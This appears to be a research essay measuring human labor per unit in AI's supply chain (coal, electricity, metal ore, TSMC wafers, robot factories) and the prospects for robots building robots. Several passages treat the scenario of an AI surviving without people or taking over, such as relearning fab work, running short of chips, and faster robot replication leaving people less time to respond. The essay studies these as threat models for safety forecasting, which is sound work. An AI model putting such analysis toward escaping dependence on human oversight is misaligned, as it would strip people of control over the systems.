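Some industries that supply AI have published figures on labor per unit of output for decades. According to the National Mining Association's *U.S. Coal Mining Productivity Trends* (2025), American coal miners worked about 79 minutes per ton in 1950 and under nine minutes in 2000, but by 2024 the figure had risen to eleven and a half minutes. American power companies and metal mines also use more labor per unit of output than they did twenty years ago. The chip manufacturer TSMC uses less labor per wafer, but the decline has averaged little more than 1% a year.

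### Dividing hours by output

Labor per unit is easiest to calculate when one source reports both hours and output, as the Pennsylvania Department of Environmental Protection does for the state's coal mines. In 2025, underground mines produced 37.3 million tons with 6.43 million hours of work, or 10.3 minutes per ton, down from 11.4 the year before. At surface mines, hours fell by 26% but output fell by 29%, so the time per ton rose from 21.6 minutes to 22.3. Surface mines would appear to be automating faster if hours were the only measure.

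The U.S. Energy Information Administration's *Annual Coal Report 2024* applies the same method to the whole country, using the hours that mines report to the federal safety agency, including maintenance and office work. For other industries, the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs by Industry* (2026) estimates hours mainly from surveys of employers and households. The bureau publishes output per hour, and labor per unit is the inverse, so a 10% rise in output per hour means a 9% fall in labor per unit (1 − 1 ÷ 1.1). Its yearly indexes, which include *Labor Productivity for Utilities* (2026), *Labor Productivity for Manufacturing* (2026) and *Labor Productivity for Mining* (2025), go back to 1987.

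These indexes don't give hours per wafer, but TSMC's reports allow a rough estimate. TSMC is the best company to track because, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), it makes nearly all leading AI chips. TSMC could process the equivalent of about 2.9 million 12-inch wafers a year at the end of 2005, and it had 20,202 employees a year later. By 2025 it had capacity for more than 17 million wafers and employed more than 90,000 people. If each employee works 2,000 hours a year, the labor behind each wafer of capacity fell from about 14 hours to 10.6. The earlier figure is probably too high, because it compares 2006 employment with 2005 capacity, which was growing quickly, so the true decline was probably slower than 1.4% a year.

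The table uses an index in which labor per unit in 1987 equals 100. The last column starts in the year each long decline ended. The metal ore figure includes the Bureau of Labor Statistics' latest changes for 2024 and 2025.

| Industry | Labor per unit at the start | Latest | Average yearly change | Yearly change since the decline ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coal, US | 1.32 hours per ton (1950) | 0.19 hours (2024) | −2.6% | +1.2% since 2000 |
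| Electric power, US | 100 (1987) | 43 (2024) | −2.2% | +0.8% since 2006 |
| Metal ore, US | 100 (1987) | 130 (2025) | +0.7% | +4.0% since 2002 |
| Semiconductors and components, US | 100 (1987) | 2.5 (2025) | −9.3% | −0.2% since 2011 |
| TSMC | 14 hours per wafer (2005–06) | 10.6 hours (2025) | −1.4% | – |

These figures show no sign that robots have begun to remove people from the physical economy as a whole. Between 2019 and 2025, output per hour fell in 54 of the 80 American manufacturing industries that the bureau covers. Weak demand explains some of this decline, since output fell in more than three quarters of the industries and companies rarely cut staff as fast as production. A rollout of robots large enough to make many workers unnecessary should eventually outweigh such effects, but none had done so by 2025.

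### What people still do in a chip factory

People rarely carry wafers in a modern chip factory. Vehicles on overhead rails take sealed pods of up to 25 wafers from machine to machine, and a robot arm inside each machine lifts the wafers out. Software routes the pods. TSMC is extending this transport system between factory areas and into packaging, where chips and memory go into a single unit. The company also uses machine learning to detect defective wafers and failing equipment.

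In Cotra and Lee's debate, Lee guessed that fabs had already automated most routine tasks and needed people mainly because machines sometimes break. TSMC's description of its fabs is consistent with this. Technicians replace worn parts and clean the chambers where gases etch or coat the wafers, then run test wafers to check the repair. Process engineers work out why a batch has too many defects and adjust the machines' settings. TSMC says it is introducing robots to make its staff more productive, but doesn't say how many hours of work the robots save.

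Some of the people who keep a fab running don't work for its owner. ASML, which makes the most advanced lithography machines, and other equipment makers keep their own engineers at customers' fabs to install and repair the machines. TSMC's headcount leaves them out. If TSMC handed more maintenance to suppliers, its measured labor per wafer would fall even if the same number of people worked in its fabs. The headcount also overcounts by including researchers and sales staff, who could stop work for a while without interrupting current wafer production. Records of everyone who enters the site, whoever employs them, would be a better source than payroll.

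The amount of work in a wafer also varies, because advanced chips need more processing steps than older ones. TSMC's labor per wafer has fallen by 24% since 2005. If its average wafer now goes through twice as many steps as it did then, labor per step has fallen by about 62%. Labor per step is the better measure of how well TSMC has automated its work, but labor per wafer is closer to measuring AI's dependence on human labor, since the chips AI uses require the extra steps.

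### When better chips look like fewer workers

The official American series shows a much larger change, with labor per unit down 97.5% since 1987. But the Bureau of Labor Statistics usually measures output by dividing the value of an industry's sales by a price index, not by counting wafers. Suppose a factory sells $100 million worth of chips in each of two years, with the same staff doing the same work, and statisticians judge that the price of a given level of performance has halved. The factory's measured output doubles and its labor per unit halves.

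The Bureau of Labor Statistics series for chips alone shows how far measured output per hour can depart from what happens in factories. The measure rose by 105.7% in 1995 and fell by 37.2% in 2012. Taken literally, the 2012 fall means that making a chip took 59% more labor than the year before. A change in prices, or in how statisticians measured them, is a much more likely explanation.

Measuring labor per unit of computing power still has some use, because AI needs computation rather than wafers. Epoch AI finds that the performance of AI chips has grown about 1.6-fold a year since 2015. If labor per chip stayed the same, labor per unit of computing power would fall by 37% a year.

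Even that would not reduce the number of workers AI needs while its use of computing grows faster. Epoch AI estimates that the AI computing capacity added each quarter doubles about every nine months, which is 2.5-fold growth a year. Dividing by 1.6, the yearly growth in capacity per chip, means the number of chips added grows by nearly 60% a year. The labor going into AI chips is therefore probably rising by more than half each year, even if each chip takes slightly less. TSMC as a whole has followed the same pattern more slowly, with labor per wafer falling by about a quarter since 2005–06 while its workforce more than quadrupled.

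### Power stations, power lines and construction crews

Labor per unit of electricity at American power companies fell by 63% between 1987 and 2006, then rose by 16% between 2006 and 2024. The increase may have continued in 2025. From 2021 to 2025, hours worked in all utilities rose by 8.9%, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Utilities* (2026), while the output of electric and gas utilities rose by 6.3%, according to the Federal Reserve Board's *Industrial Production* (2026). The comparison is rough because the hours include water utilities.

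The labor needed per megawatt-hour depends heavily on the type of power plant. A nuclear plant with one 1,000-megawatt reactor typically employs 500 to 800 people, while a gas plant of the same size may need only a few dozen. The table uses illustrative staff numbers and assumes that each employee works 2,000 hours a year.

| Plant | Staff per 1,000 megawatts | Average output as a share of capacity | Staff time per megawatt-hour |
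|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 650 | 90% | 10 minutes |
| Solar | 50 | 25% | 3 minutes |
| Gas | 35 | 60% | 50 seconds |

Solar needs only slightly more staff than gas per megawatt of capacity, but more than three times as many per megawatt-hour, because solar panels produce nothing at night. With these numbers, a country that replaced its nuclear plants with gas would cut the labor in its power stations by more than 90% without automating anything. If AI companies paid for new reactors, the average labor per megawatt-hour would rise. A useful series would therefore track each type of plant separately and include the people who supply its fuel, since a gas plant can't run without the crews who drill wells and maintain pipelines.

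Line repair needs its own measure, because an AI could keep its power stations running with very little labor and still lose its electricity when a tree fell on a line. The official index combines power stations with the grid, but repair work depends more on the length of the lines and the weather than on how much electricity they carry. Reasonable measures would be labor hours per mile of line per year and the crew hours needed to repair storm damage.

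Utilities' hours leave out most construction work, because statisticians count it in a different industry. If building the 1,000-megawatt gas plant takes two million hours of work, construction adds about 46 seconds to each megawatt-hour over 30 years, nearly as much as the staff who run the plant. When demand is growing quickly, construction can easily take more labor than operation, because crews do all the building before a plant produces any electricity.

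New plants also need transformers and other electrical equipment. In the American industry that makes them, output per hour of labor has risen by 0.8% a year since 1987, and it fell by 5.3% in 2025. In the category that includes chipmaking machines, it has risen by 0.5% a year. Labor per unit of output can therefore fall quickly in the most visible part of a supply chain while hardly changing a step or two upstream.

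### Coal, contractors and poorer ore

Labor per ton of coal fell partly because production moved from underground to surface mines, where each ton takes much less work. Between 1950 and 2024, output per hour of labor grew about 4.5-fold in both types of mine, but nearly sevenfold across all mines because of this shift. Geology also makes a large difference, even among underground mines. In 2024, Montana's underground mines produced 12.66 tons per hour of labor, while Pennsylvania's underground mines for anthracite, a hard type of coal, produced 0.53.

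The recent increase in labor per ton is probably due in part to minimum crews. A mine that sells half as much coal still needs people to run the ventilation and inspect the roof, so labor per ton can rise in a shrinking industry even if its machines are improving. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, output fell faster than hours from 2007 to 2019. By the bureau's measure, hours have fallen faster than output since 2019, and output per hour rose by 7.1% in 2025.

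The figure for hours per ton of coal also leaves out contractors. The National Mining Association (2025) gives average employment of 66,818 in 2024 with contractors and 43,929 without them. If contractors worked the same hours as employees, a ton of coal would take about 17.5 minutes of labor instead of 11.5. Contractors made up about a third of the workforce in both 2017 and 2024, so omitting them makes labor per ton look too low without much affecting the recent trend.

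The omission matters more in oil and gas. In 2025, output per hour rose by 13.9% at companies that extract oil and gas but fell by 9.8% in support activities for mining, which include drilling wells under contract. The extraction companies employ only 118,100 people, compared with 270,900 in support activities. The first figure on its own looks like rapid automation, but an accurate figure for the labor in a unit of gas would have to combine the two groups.

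Metal mining has the worst record. American mines need about two and a half times as much labor per unit of output as in 2002. A likely cause is falling ore grades, meaning less metal in each ton of ore. Even if no copper is lost in processing, a mine has to process 100 tons of ore for each ton of copper at a grade of 1%, and 200 tons at 0.5%. If the mine halves its labor per ton of ore while the grade falls by half, its labor per ton of copper stays the same. Hours per ton of ore are therefore a better measure of automation, and hours per ton of metal are a better measure of how much labor AI's supply chain needs.

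Total hours worked in US metal mines also grew, from 91.2 million in 2021 to 102.2 million in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Hours Worked for Mining* (2026). Cotra would expect the opposite in AI's supply chain if her forecast is right, although the United States is only one of many countries that supply AI's metals.

### Driverless trucks in open-pit mines

Haul trucks, which carry rock out of open-pit mines, are the best-known exception. The July 2024 edition of GlobalData's report on autonomous mining trucks counted 2,080 that can drive themselves. GlobeNewswire's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector* (2025) gave 3,832 a year later, and GlobalData's *Development of Autonomous Trucks in the Global Mining Sector, 2026* (2026) counts 5,684. Mining Technology also reports China's number for 2024.

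| | July 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| China | 562 | 2,090 | 3,843 |
| Rest of the world | 1,518 | 1,742 | 1,841 |
| Total | 2,080 | 3,832 | 5,684 |

The total grew by 48% in the latest year, a rate that would double it in about 21 months. Almost all of the growth was in China. The rest of the world added only 99 trucks, or 6%. The count includes "autonomous-ready" trucks, which may still have drivers. Earlier figures aren't always consistent either. S&P Global (2023) reported GlobalData's count of 975 trucks in Australia in May 2023, more than the 927 that GlobalData gave for July 2024.

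Even if every truck in the worldwide count ran continuously with nobody aboard, the fleet would replace only about 28,000 people, at about five drivers per truck. That is a small fraction of the tens of millions of people Cotra guessed AI needs.

Driverless trucks are spreading to mines that produce metals used in chips and power lines. Pitts reports that the manufacturer Komatsu put its 1,000th very large driverless truck into service in April 2026, at a gold mine in Nevada. At the Bagdad copper mine in Arizona, the owner, Freeport-McMoRan, has converted a fleet of 33 trucks to run without drivers. Those trucks would replace about 165 drivers, or 0.4% of the 45,200 people who work in American metal mines, so it isn't surprising that the national figures show no visible effect.

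Driving is also only one of the jobs at a mine. People still maintain the trucks, change their tires, place explosives and keep the roads passable. S&P Global's article shows a worker at one of BHP's Australian iron ore mines cleaning solar panels by hand, a job mining companies hope robots will take over.

Some of the remaining work has moved rather than disappeared. Mining companies run iron ore mines in Western Australia from control centers in Perth, more than a thousand kilometers away. If a company counts only the people at the mine, moving a job to Perth looks the same as automating it. Mining Technology found almost 300 mines using trucks, loaders and drills with no driver on board, but its total includes machines that a person steers from a distance. Ten of those mines have 30% of the machines, so most of the others have barely begun to use them.

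### Why a steady decline does not reach zero

Suppose all these industries returned to a steady decline in labor per unit of 3% a year, a little faster than American coal mining has managed since 1950. After t years, labor per unit would be

h(t) = h(0) × 0.97ᵗ.

If the labor needed per unit of output fell by 3% a year, it would halve in about 23 years (ln 2 ÷ −ln 0.97) and fall by 90% in about 76. If output stayed the same and AI needs 20 million people today, reducing that number to 1,000 would take about 325 years. If output also grew by 3% a year, the number of people would hardly fall. In practice, the number would stop falling sooner, when it reached the minimum crew each site has to keep.

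Extrapolating the average is therefore a poor way to predict when people will become unnecessary, and a slow decline doesn't show that the date is centuries away. In the past, specialized machines each took over part of a job, but Cotra expects general-purpose robots to take over whole jobs at around the same time.

### Counting the work that nobody attends

The number of tasks that machines complete with no person present or watching remotely would be a better signal than average labor. A fab might have 100 essential tasks, each taking one hour of labor a day. If machines did 90% of every task, a person would spend six minutes finishing each one. If machines instead did 90 tasks alone, people would do the other ten as before. Average labor would fall by 90% in both cases, but in the first the fab could not complete any task without people, while in the second only ten tasks would be left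 to automate.

The second fab would still stop, and how soon would depend on which ten tasks were left. For each essential task, the fab could record the share of times nobody took part and the longest the task has gone without human help. Companies could inflate a simple count of automated tasks by splitting one into twenty, so auditors would need a fixed list of tasks.

Very little data exists on whole tasks done without human labor. Counts of driverless trucks come closest, because a truck with an empty cab and no remote driver is doing a whole task alone. GlobalData also tracks the percentage of trucks at each mine that are driverless, which is more informative than the world total because a mine can do without truck drivers only if all its trucks are driverless. In the power industry, many substations, solar farms and hydroelectric stations run for long periods with nobody on site, but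 someone usually watches them from a control room, and a crew has to drive out when equipment fails.

Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure* partly provides the map of AI's supply chain that Cotra asked for. It covers 394 sites and 109 stages, from quartz mines to AI services. At 32 of the stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. The map records each stage's location, sources and risks, but its listed fields don't include the number of workers or which tasks run unattended. Adding those two fields would make it far more useful for tracking AI's dependence on human labor. Researchers could begin with the 32 stages with concentrated supply, because a stoppage there would be the hardest for an AI to work around. Even if 95% of the 109 stages could run without people, five or six would still need them.

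### Could an AI run a fab from the manuals?

A fab might run unattended for weeks and still depend on what its engineers know. Lee asked Cotra to imagine that everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but the machines and textbooks remained. He thought the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the fabs. Thousands of people in Taiwan each know something very specific, such as the settings that stop a particular machine from causing a particular fault, and much of this knowledge has never been written down.

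Cotra replied that companies will train AI on the knowledge because it would be profitable to have AI do these workers' jobs, and that future AI may also be intelligent enough to work out what is missing. It could read the textbooks, do the job badly at first and improve by trial and error.

Lee wondered whether replacing a fab's staff would make it run much faster, and if not, why doing so would be very profitable. Cotra answered that the profit would come from building more fabs. Lee agreed, and suggested that the main obstacle to building them in America might be transferring tacit knowledge. If he is right, that strengthens Cotra's case, because companies would have a strong reason to record what their engineers know.

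TSMC has been recording some of its workers' knowledge for years. Its employees registered 656,387 trade secrets between 2013 and 2025, about seven per current employee. It also gives staff simple programming tools to turn their manufacturing experience into standard procedures. Both practices make it less likely that all the important knowledge exists only in people's heads. But employees can register only what they realize they know, and an AI outside TSMC would not have access to the records.

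Trial and error would be slow because an advanced wafer takes roughly three months to pass through a fab. An AI could try many settings at once and test single steps much faster, but some defects appear only in the finished chip. AI Impacts estimates that an AI population without new chips would dwindle over about a decade. If relearning the work took the decades that Lee suggests, the AI would probably run out of chips first. It could survive the loss of tacit knowledge if relearning took three or four years and robots could do the physical work.

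If AI is acquiring the knowledge of TSMC's engineers, each new fab should need fewer visiting engineers from Taiwan than the last. TSMC could report how many it sends to each site, how long they stay and how soon the new fab produces as few defective chips as the old ones. Its first Arizona factory began volume production in late 2024, so the knowledge can move to another continent, at least when experienced people help transfer it.

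## Can robots make more robots without people?

A mine or chip factory that needed no staff would still depend on people if people had to build its replacement machines. This dependence also limits growth today, because a company that wants many more machines eventually needs more workers to make them. Machines that could build both their own replacements and additional machines would remove that limit.

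Suppose 1,000 workers each build ten machines a year. Output stays at 10,000 machines a year until someone hires more workers. Now suppose 1,000 machines can each build one more machine a year, along with everything the new machine needs. There are 2,000 machines after one year and about a million after ten. The economists Trammell and Korinek find that automating production to this point would dramatically raise economic growth, even without automating research.

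An AI trying to survive without people would not need to grow nearly this fast, as long as its machines built their replacements before wearing out. No single robot would have to copy itself. Forethought expects that many factories, each making parts for other machines, could reproduce only as a group.

### How much of itself can a factory make?

In 1980 a NASA summer study, later published as *Advanced Automation for Space Missions*, designed a factory for the Moon that would mine lunar soil and build copies of itself. It would start from about 100 tons of equipment. The designers hoped it could make 90 to 96% of its own mass. The rest would come from Earth as "vitamin parts", light, hard-to-make items such as microelectronics and ball bearings.

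The study called this property closure, the share of a machine's requirements that a production system can meet without outside supply or human work. That share depends heavily on what one counts. The table describes an imaginary group of factories that makes a robot's frame, gears, screws and wiring but buys its chips, sensors and bearings.

| Closure by | What the factories do themselves | Closure |
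|---|---|---|
| Parts | Make 1,900 of 2,000 parts | 95% |
| Mass | Make 63 of 70 kilograms | 90% |
| Value | Make $5,500 of the $10,000 worth of parts | 55% |
| Labor | Do 42 of 210 hours of work without people | 20% |

Closure by parts usually gives the highest figure, because a screw counts as much as a processor. Closure by labor comes closest to measuring AI's dependence on people.

Factories with very high closure, meaning they make nearly all of their machines' mass, can still depend on outside supplies. If they make a share c of that mass, each ton of outside supplies is enough for 1 ÷ (1 − c) tons of machines. That is 20 tons at 95% closure and 100 tons at 99%, but in both cases production stops when the supplies run out. The NASA designers could plan to send chips from Earth, but an AI without people would have to make its own.

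### FANUC's unattended factories

FANUC, a Japanese manufacturer of robots and machine tools, has the longest record of robots making robots. Machine Design's *Barely There* reports that by 2001 the company was using lights-out production, in which a factory runs with nobody inside. By one estimate, its robots build 50 robots every 24 hours and can run unattended for up to 30 days. The journal article *Direct input and output system* also describes 720 hours (30 days) of continuous unattended production at FANUC, and credits both the robots and an automated system for handling materials.

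FANUC's own descriptions of its factories show that machining, the cutting of metal parts to shape, is easier to leave unattended than assembly. According to FANUC's *Introduction of Factories*, robots and machine tools make parts through nights and weekends with nobody present, but people work beside robots to assemble machine-tool spindles and heavy parts of other machines. In the robot factory, finished robots move automatically to a test area, where machines test them. FANUC does not say how much of the robots' assembly people do.

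FANUC's *Tsukuba Machining Factory* describes a plant that makes robot parts using 13 groups of equipment, each with four to six machine tools and the same number of robots. Robots pick raw castings out of jumbled bins, load them into the machine tools and remove rough edges afterward. Small stoppages would ruin a long unattended run, so when a camera fails to find a part, the system tries again instead of waiting for a person. Visual inspection and checking screws are still difficult to automate.

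FANUC also makes its own motors, amplifiers and controllers, so it produces a larger share of its robots' parts than a company that only assembles robots. It still has to buy chips and raw materials.

Dividing the hours worked by all of FANUC's staff by the number of robots it makes gives a rough upper limit on its own labor per robot. IFR reported in 2021 that the company made about 8,000 robots a month, and Google's company profile lists about 10,000 employees. If each employee works 2,000 hours a year, that is 20 million hours for 96,000 robots, or about 208 hours per robot. The true figure must be much lower, because these employees also make, sell and service FANUC's other products, but the estimate leaves out suppliers' workers. The 50 robots a day come to about 1,500 a month, less than a fifth of FANUC's monthly output in 2021.

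### Humanoids that help build humanoids

On September 12, 2026, UBTECH opened a factory in Liuzhou, China, that it says can produce a humanoid every ten minutes and more than 10,000 a year. The company calls this robots building robots. Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026) reports that UBTECH's Cruzr models unstack, load and carry materials there, working with human operators.

*China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* (Kanchwala, 2026) lists the equipment used in final assembly as robotic arms, driverless carts, rotating worktables and power-assist manipulators. A power-assist manipulator takes the weight of a heavy part while a person guides it, so people evidently do some of the assembly. Each finished robot then goes through more than four hours of testing.

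UBTECH's numbers suggest that its factory runs only about as many hours as a person works. At ten minutes each, 10,000 robots take about 1,670 hours to make, less than a full-time employee works in a year. If the line ran nonstop, it would make over 52,000 in a year. UBTECH may lack buyers for that many, since it sold only 921 full-size humanoids in the first half of 2026. The ten-minute pace is also still mostly a simulation result, according to an AI-written summary in Le Fil Robotique's *UBTECH met en service la super usine intelligente de robots humanoïdes* (2026).

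UBTECH does not appear to have published how many people work on the line, the only figure missing to calculate assembly labor per robot. If 60 people worked on a line that finished a robot every ten minutes, each robot would take ten hours of human work (60 people × 1/6 hour).

Other makers disclose no more about how much human labor their production uses. *Automated humanoids production line in place* (Qiu, 2026) reports that a line in Foshan built by Leju Robotics and Dongfang Precision produces a humanoid every 30 minutes. The line would have to run almost 14 hours every day to make the planned 10,000 a year, but even a line described as automated could do that with two shifts of workers. AgiBot announces how many robots it has made, but not how many hours of work they took. Figure said in 2025 that its factory could eventually use humanoids to help build other humanoids. Agility designed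 its Oregon factory to make up to 10,000 robots a year and planned to have its Digit robots move materials there, but it has barely begun making its newest model. Tesla's Optimus was doing little factory work of any kind at the start of 2026, including building more Optimus robots.

These announcements mostly show that robot factories use robots, not that they can run without people. Even a factory that runs unattended for hours can still depend on human labor. Suppose 100 people spend eight hours a day loading materials, changing tools and fixing faults so that a factory can run alone for the other 16. The factory is unattended for two thirds of the day but still needs all 100 people. A better record would give the longest run with nobody inside or watching remotely, and the hours people spent preparing for it and clearing up afterward.

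### The labor hidden in the parts

Assembly is also a small part of the work of making a robot. People mine the metal, cast the housings, grind the gears and build the machines that do these jobs. Input-output tables can count this indirect labor. Let l be a list of the human hours each industry uses directly per unit of output. A is again the table of inputs, including replacement equipment, and I the identity matrix. The total labor in each product is

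λ = l(I − A)⁻¹ = l + lA + lA² + …

For a robot, the first term in the series is the human labor used to assemble it. The second is the human labor used to make its parts, the third is the labor used to supply the parts makers, and so on back to the mines.

A simple case has only two industries. Assembling a robot takes ten hours and one kit of parts. Making a kit takes 150 hours directly, and wears out machinery that itself contains a quarter of a kit's worth of parts. The total labor in a kit, p, is therefore

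p = 150 + 0.25p,

which gives 200 hours. The whole robot takes 210 hours. If robots cut assembly from ten hours to one, the total falls to 201, or by about 4%. The company could truthfully announce that it had automated 90% of assembly. Cutting the labor in the parts by just 10% would save more than twice as many hours.

Unitree's accounts suggest that real humanoids follow the same pattern, though less strongly. If direct labor's 8% share of Unitree's costs also holds for humanoids, it comes to about 4,900 yuan for each one made in 2025, compared with at least 50,000 for materials. If workers cost 50 yuan an hour, Unitree's own staff spent at most about 100 hours on each humanoid. If a third of the money for materials ended up as wages at the same rate, producing the materials took about 330 hours of labor. The hourly cost and the one-third share are guesses, but with any plausible values,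 most of the labor takes place outside the final factory.

### Davidson and Hadshar's three stages

If machines also took over the upstream work, this could lead to what Forethought's Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar call an industrial explosion, in which robot factories build more and better robot factories. They expect three stages. In the first, AI directs human workers until they can't work any more efficiently. In the second, robots gradually replace those workers until fully autonomous factories can make more robots. In the third, very small machines replace the factories. These machines can copy themselves faster because small things take less time to build.

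Davidson and Hadshar estimate that once robots could do all physical work, their number would at first double in about a year. One of their calculations starts from American manufacturing, which added $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 using $5.4 trillion of physical capital. If all of that value took the form of new equipment, the factories could reproduce their capital in about two years. Round-the-clock operation and better management by AI might shorten this to a year or less.

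They also calculate how soon a humanoid would earn back the cost of building it. A robot that costs $100,000 and works as well as the best human workers, day and night, would do so in about five months. Building new factories as well would extend this to a year or two, though cheap AI labor in design and management might then cut that to about a year. They trust this calculation less than the first and describe the whole analysis as a rough research note.

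Davidson and Hadshar also expect growth to accelerate, because robots should become cheaper to make as their numbers rise. They estimate that the number of robots would double between one and five times before the growth rate doubled. Unitree's accounts suggest slower progress, with costs falling by only roughly 7% per doubling. At that rate, halving costs would take between nine and ten doublings. As an upper limit on speed, Davidson and Hadshar suggest doubling times of days or weeks, since fruit flies can double their numbers in days. But robots that make more robots would also need to make complex equipment such as lithography machines, which fruit flies do not, so this limit is of little use for predicting growth in the coming decades.

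How fast robots could make more robots matters to people worried about AI takeover because many routes to takeover depend on AI controlling new physical infrastructure. Faster growth would give people less time to notice and respond.

### Binder's yearly doubling

Binder makes a more detailed estimate from the 2017 US tables of 402 industries. He asks how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and every industry kept using 2017 methods. The calculation goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann. Each industry's output has to cover what other industries use up and what they need in order to expand, so

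x = Ax + gKx,

where x is a list of the industries' yearly outputs, K records the equipment and buildings each industry needs per dollar of yearly output, and g is the growth rate. The largest g that solves the equation is the fastest rate at which every industry can grow together.

With a single industry, the equation becomes g = (1 − a) ÷ k. Suppose each dollar of output uses up 60 cents of inputs and worn-out equipment (a = 0.6) and requires 50 cents' worth of equipment to produce (k = 0.5). Then the growth rate g is 0.4 ÷ 0.5, or 0.8 a year, and the economy doubles in about ten months (ln 2 ÷ 0.8). Today's economy grows far more slowly because people consume about four fifths of what it produces, and because there would be no workers for extra factories.

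*The AI Industrial Explosion* adds costs and delays one at a time. Each row of the table keeps the assumptions above it.

| Assumption added | Doubling time at current operating hours | Doubling time running day and night |
|---|---|---|
| Machine labor is free | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and computing cost money | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels cost twice as much | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
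| New equipment takes a month to come into use, and buildings six months | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

The price of robots has little effect on how fast the economy grows. The second row is based on a $30,000 robot, and if robots and computing cost ten times as much, the doubling time at current hours rises only from 1.2 years to 2.1. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, robot factories make up just 1.4% of output, while machinery grows from 1.1% of output today to 17.1% and construction from 4.7% to 19.5%. Growth this fast would therefore depend far more on excavators, machine tools and steel than on humanoids.

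The American economy doesn't yet have this mix of industries. In Binder's model of the transition, energy, the slowest essential industry to expand, would take about four years to double its output the first time and about two years the second. The number of robots would reach tens of millions within a few years.

Binder's and Forethought's results agree, but they aren't fully independent. Forethought credits Binder and a colleague with suggesting the calculation based on manufacturing capital.

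### Objections to the explosion

Binder's estimate is conditional on AI and robots being able to do every job in the physical economy, and he acknowledges that economists who predict slow growth may be right to doubt this. *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (Moorhouse, 2026) is an interview with Binder about the series. Someone who reposted it objected that the analysis shows an industrial explosion is possible but gives very little indication of how likely it is. That seems right, because the tables can show that factories are productive enough to copy themselves quickly, but not whether a robot can repair them.

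Jones and Tonetti challenge the assumption. In their model, if no new tasks are automated, productivity growth falls dramatically even though machines keep getting better at the tasks they already do. Their baseline projection eventually produces explosive growth, but output is only 4% higher by 2040 and 19% higher by 2060. Binder replies that workers freed from other jobs could do the remaining tasks, but an AI operating without people could not rely on those workers.

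Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, weighed nine arguments against explosive growth, including regulation and production bottlenecks. They concluded that explosive growth was plausible if AI could broadly replace human labor, but that high confidence in it was unwarranted. Binder thinks regulation would mostly move the factories elsewhere, because any country that allowed them would soon be much richer than those that didn't.

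The most important objection for AI's own supply chain concerns chips. In the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, one reader argued that doubling advanced chip production every year might be the main bottleneck, since the industry is very complex and slow to expand. Binder answered that chip production is a small share of the capital the economy would need, so investors could make up for long delays by building more capacity. He added that he had not studied the question in detail and might have missed a bottleneck within a broader industry.

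That is a weakness of his method, because the tables assume each dollar buys average equipment, while an advanced chip factory needs particular lithography machines from one supplier. Another reader suggested that older kinds of chip might be much easier to mass-produce. An AI that ran more slowly on older chips could partly avoid the bottleneck, though it would need more electricity for the same work.

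Other readers asked who would buy all this output, since people can't use a new car every other day. One reply was that factory owners could keep reinvesting for reasons unrelated to consumers, such as an arms race. Binder calculates that an economy reinvesting only half its output would still double every 20 months. Limited demand is a good reason to doubt that people would choose such rapid growth, but an AI that controlled the factories wouldn't need customers.

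Shortages of raw materials would probably slow growth rather than stop it. Mining is only about 1% of output, and Binder expects oil to be the one resource that runs short. Replacing fossil fuels with solar panels, batteries and nuclear plants at today's costs would lengthen the doubling time to nearly two years.

### Measuring the loop

The most useful indicator would be the human hours needed to make one robot, including its parts, which is the robot's entry in λ. A manufacturer could start with the 20 parts that contain the most labor and ask each supplier for its hours and output. National tables could fill in the rest. The count should include technicians, contractors, remote operators and people who build replacement machinery. It should also track a single robot model, because a simpler robot takes less labor even if nothing has been automated.

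Governments or auditors could also track the share of parts that factories make unattended, weighting each part by the hours people used to spend making it. Without the weighting, the share would exaggerate progress. If 1,500 of a robot's 2,000 parts are screws, a highly automated screw factory could bring the share to 75% while saving very little labor. FANUC could probably report a weighted figure for machined parts already, and comparing its machining with its assembly would show which work still needed people.

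A third measure is how long a factory would take to reproduce its own equipment. If V is the value of the equipment it makes in a year and E is the cost of replacing everything it uses, the reproduction time is

T = E ÷ V.

This measure is easy to misuse. A factory that uses 200 robots and makes 10,000 a year can reproduce its robots in about a week, but it can't make its own building, machine tools or chips. A sock factory might earn enough in a year to replace its knitting machines without being able to make a single one. E should therefore include the suppliers' equipment, and V should include only the kinds of machine the group of factories actually uses. Any essential machine the group can't make should be listed separately, because even one makes the true reproduction time infinite.

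Factories with many workers can also reproduce their equipment quickly. A short reproduction time would therefore be a sign of approaching self-sufficiency only if the human hours needed to build each machine were also falling toward zero, in the parts factories as well as on the assembly line.

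## Could the bottleneck close suddenly?

Building more robots takes factories months or years, but a company can update the software on every robot it has already sold in a day. A hardware overhang exists when robot bodies can do far more than their current control software allows. Better software could then put that unused ability to work almost at once, and data on robot shipments or labor hours would give little warning.

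The argument that this could happen has four steps:

1. Tens of thousands of humanoids and millions of industrial robots already exist.
2. Poor control limits what they can do more than weak hands or motors.
3. Once one robot's software can do a job, a company can copy it to every similar robot.
4. A single advance in control could therefore raise the output of the whole fleet.

Nobody disputes the first step. Experts disagree about the second, the third leaves out the cost of running the software, and the fourth depends on the size of the fleet.

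### Is control the main limit?

Binder says that hardware is not holding back robotic automation. Industrial arms have been stronger and more precise than human arms for over half a century, but they couldn't see or think, so engineers had to program every motion at great expense. People have done skilled work through machines for even longer. They have handled radioactive material with remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and have also built underwater structures and performed surgery by remote control. Binder adds that robot hands are already better than the split-hook prostheses amputees use to farm and weld, which are two rigid fingers on a cable with no sense of touch.

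In *Robotic versus Human Teleoperation for Remote Ultrasound* (2025), fifteen volunteers scanned an artificial body part through a robot arm and kept the blood vessels centered almost as well as when they held the probe themselves. The arm pressed harder and less steadily than a person following the same instructions, which would matter to a patient.

Cotra also leans toward seeing control as the bigger limit. In her debate with Lee, she said that if AI became able to operate today's bodies well, the question would be how many it needed.

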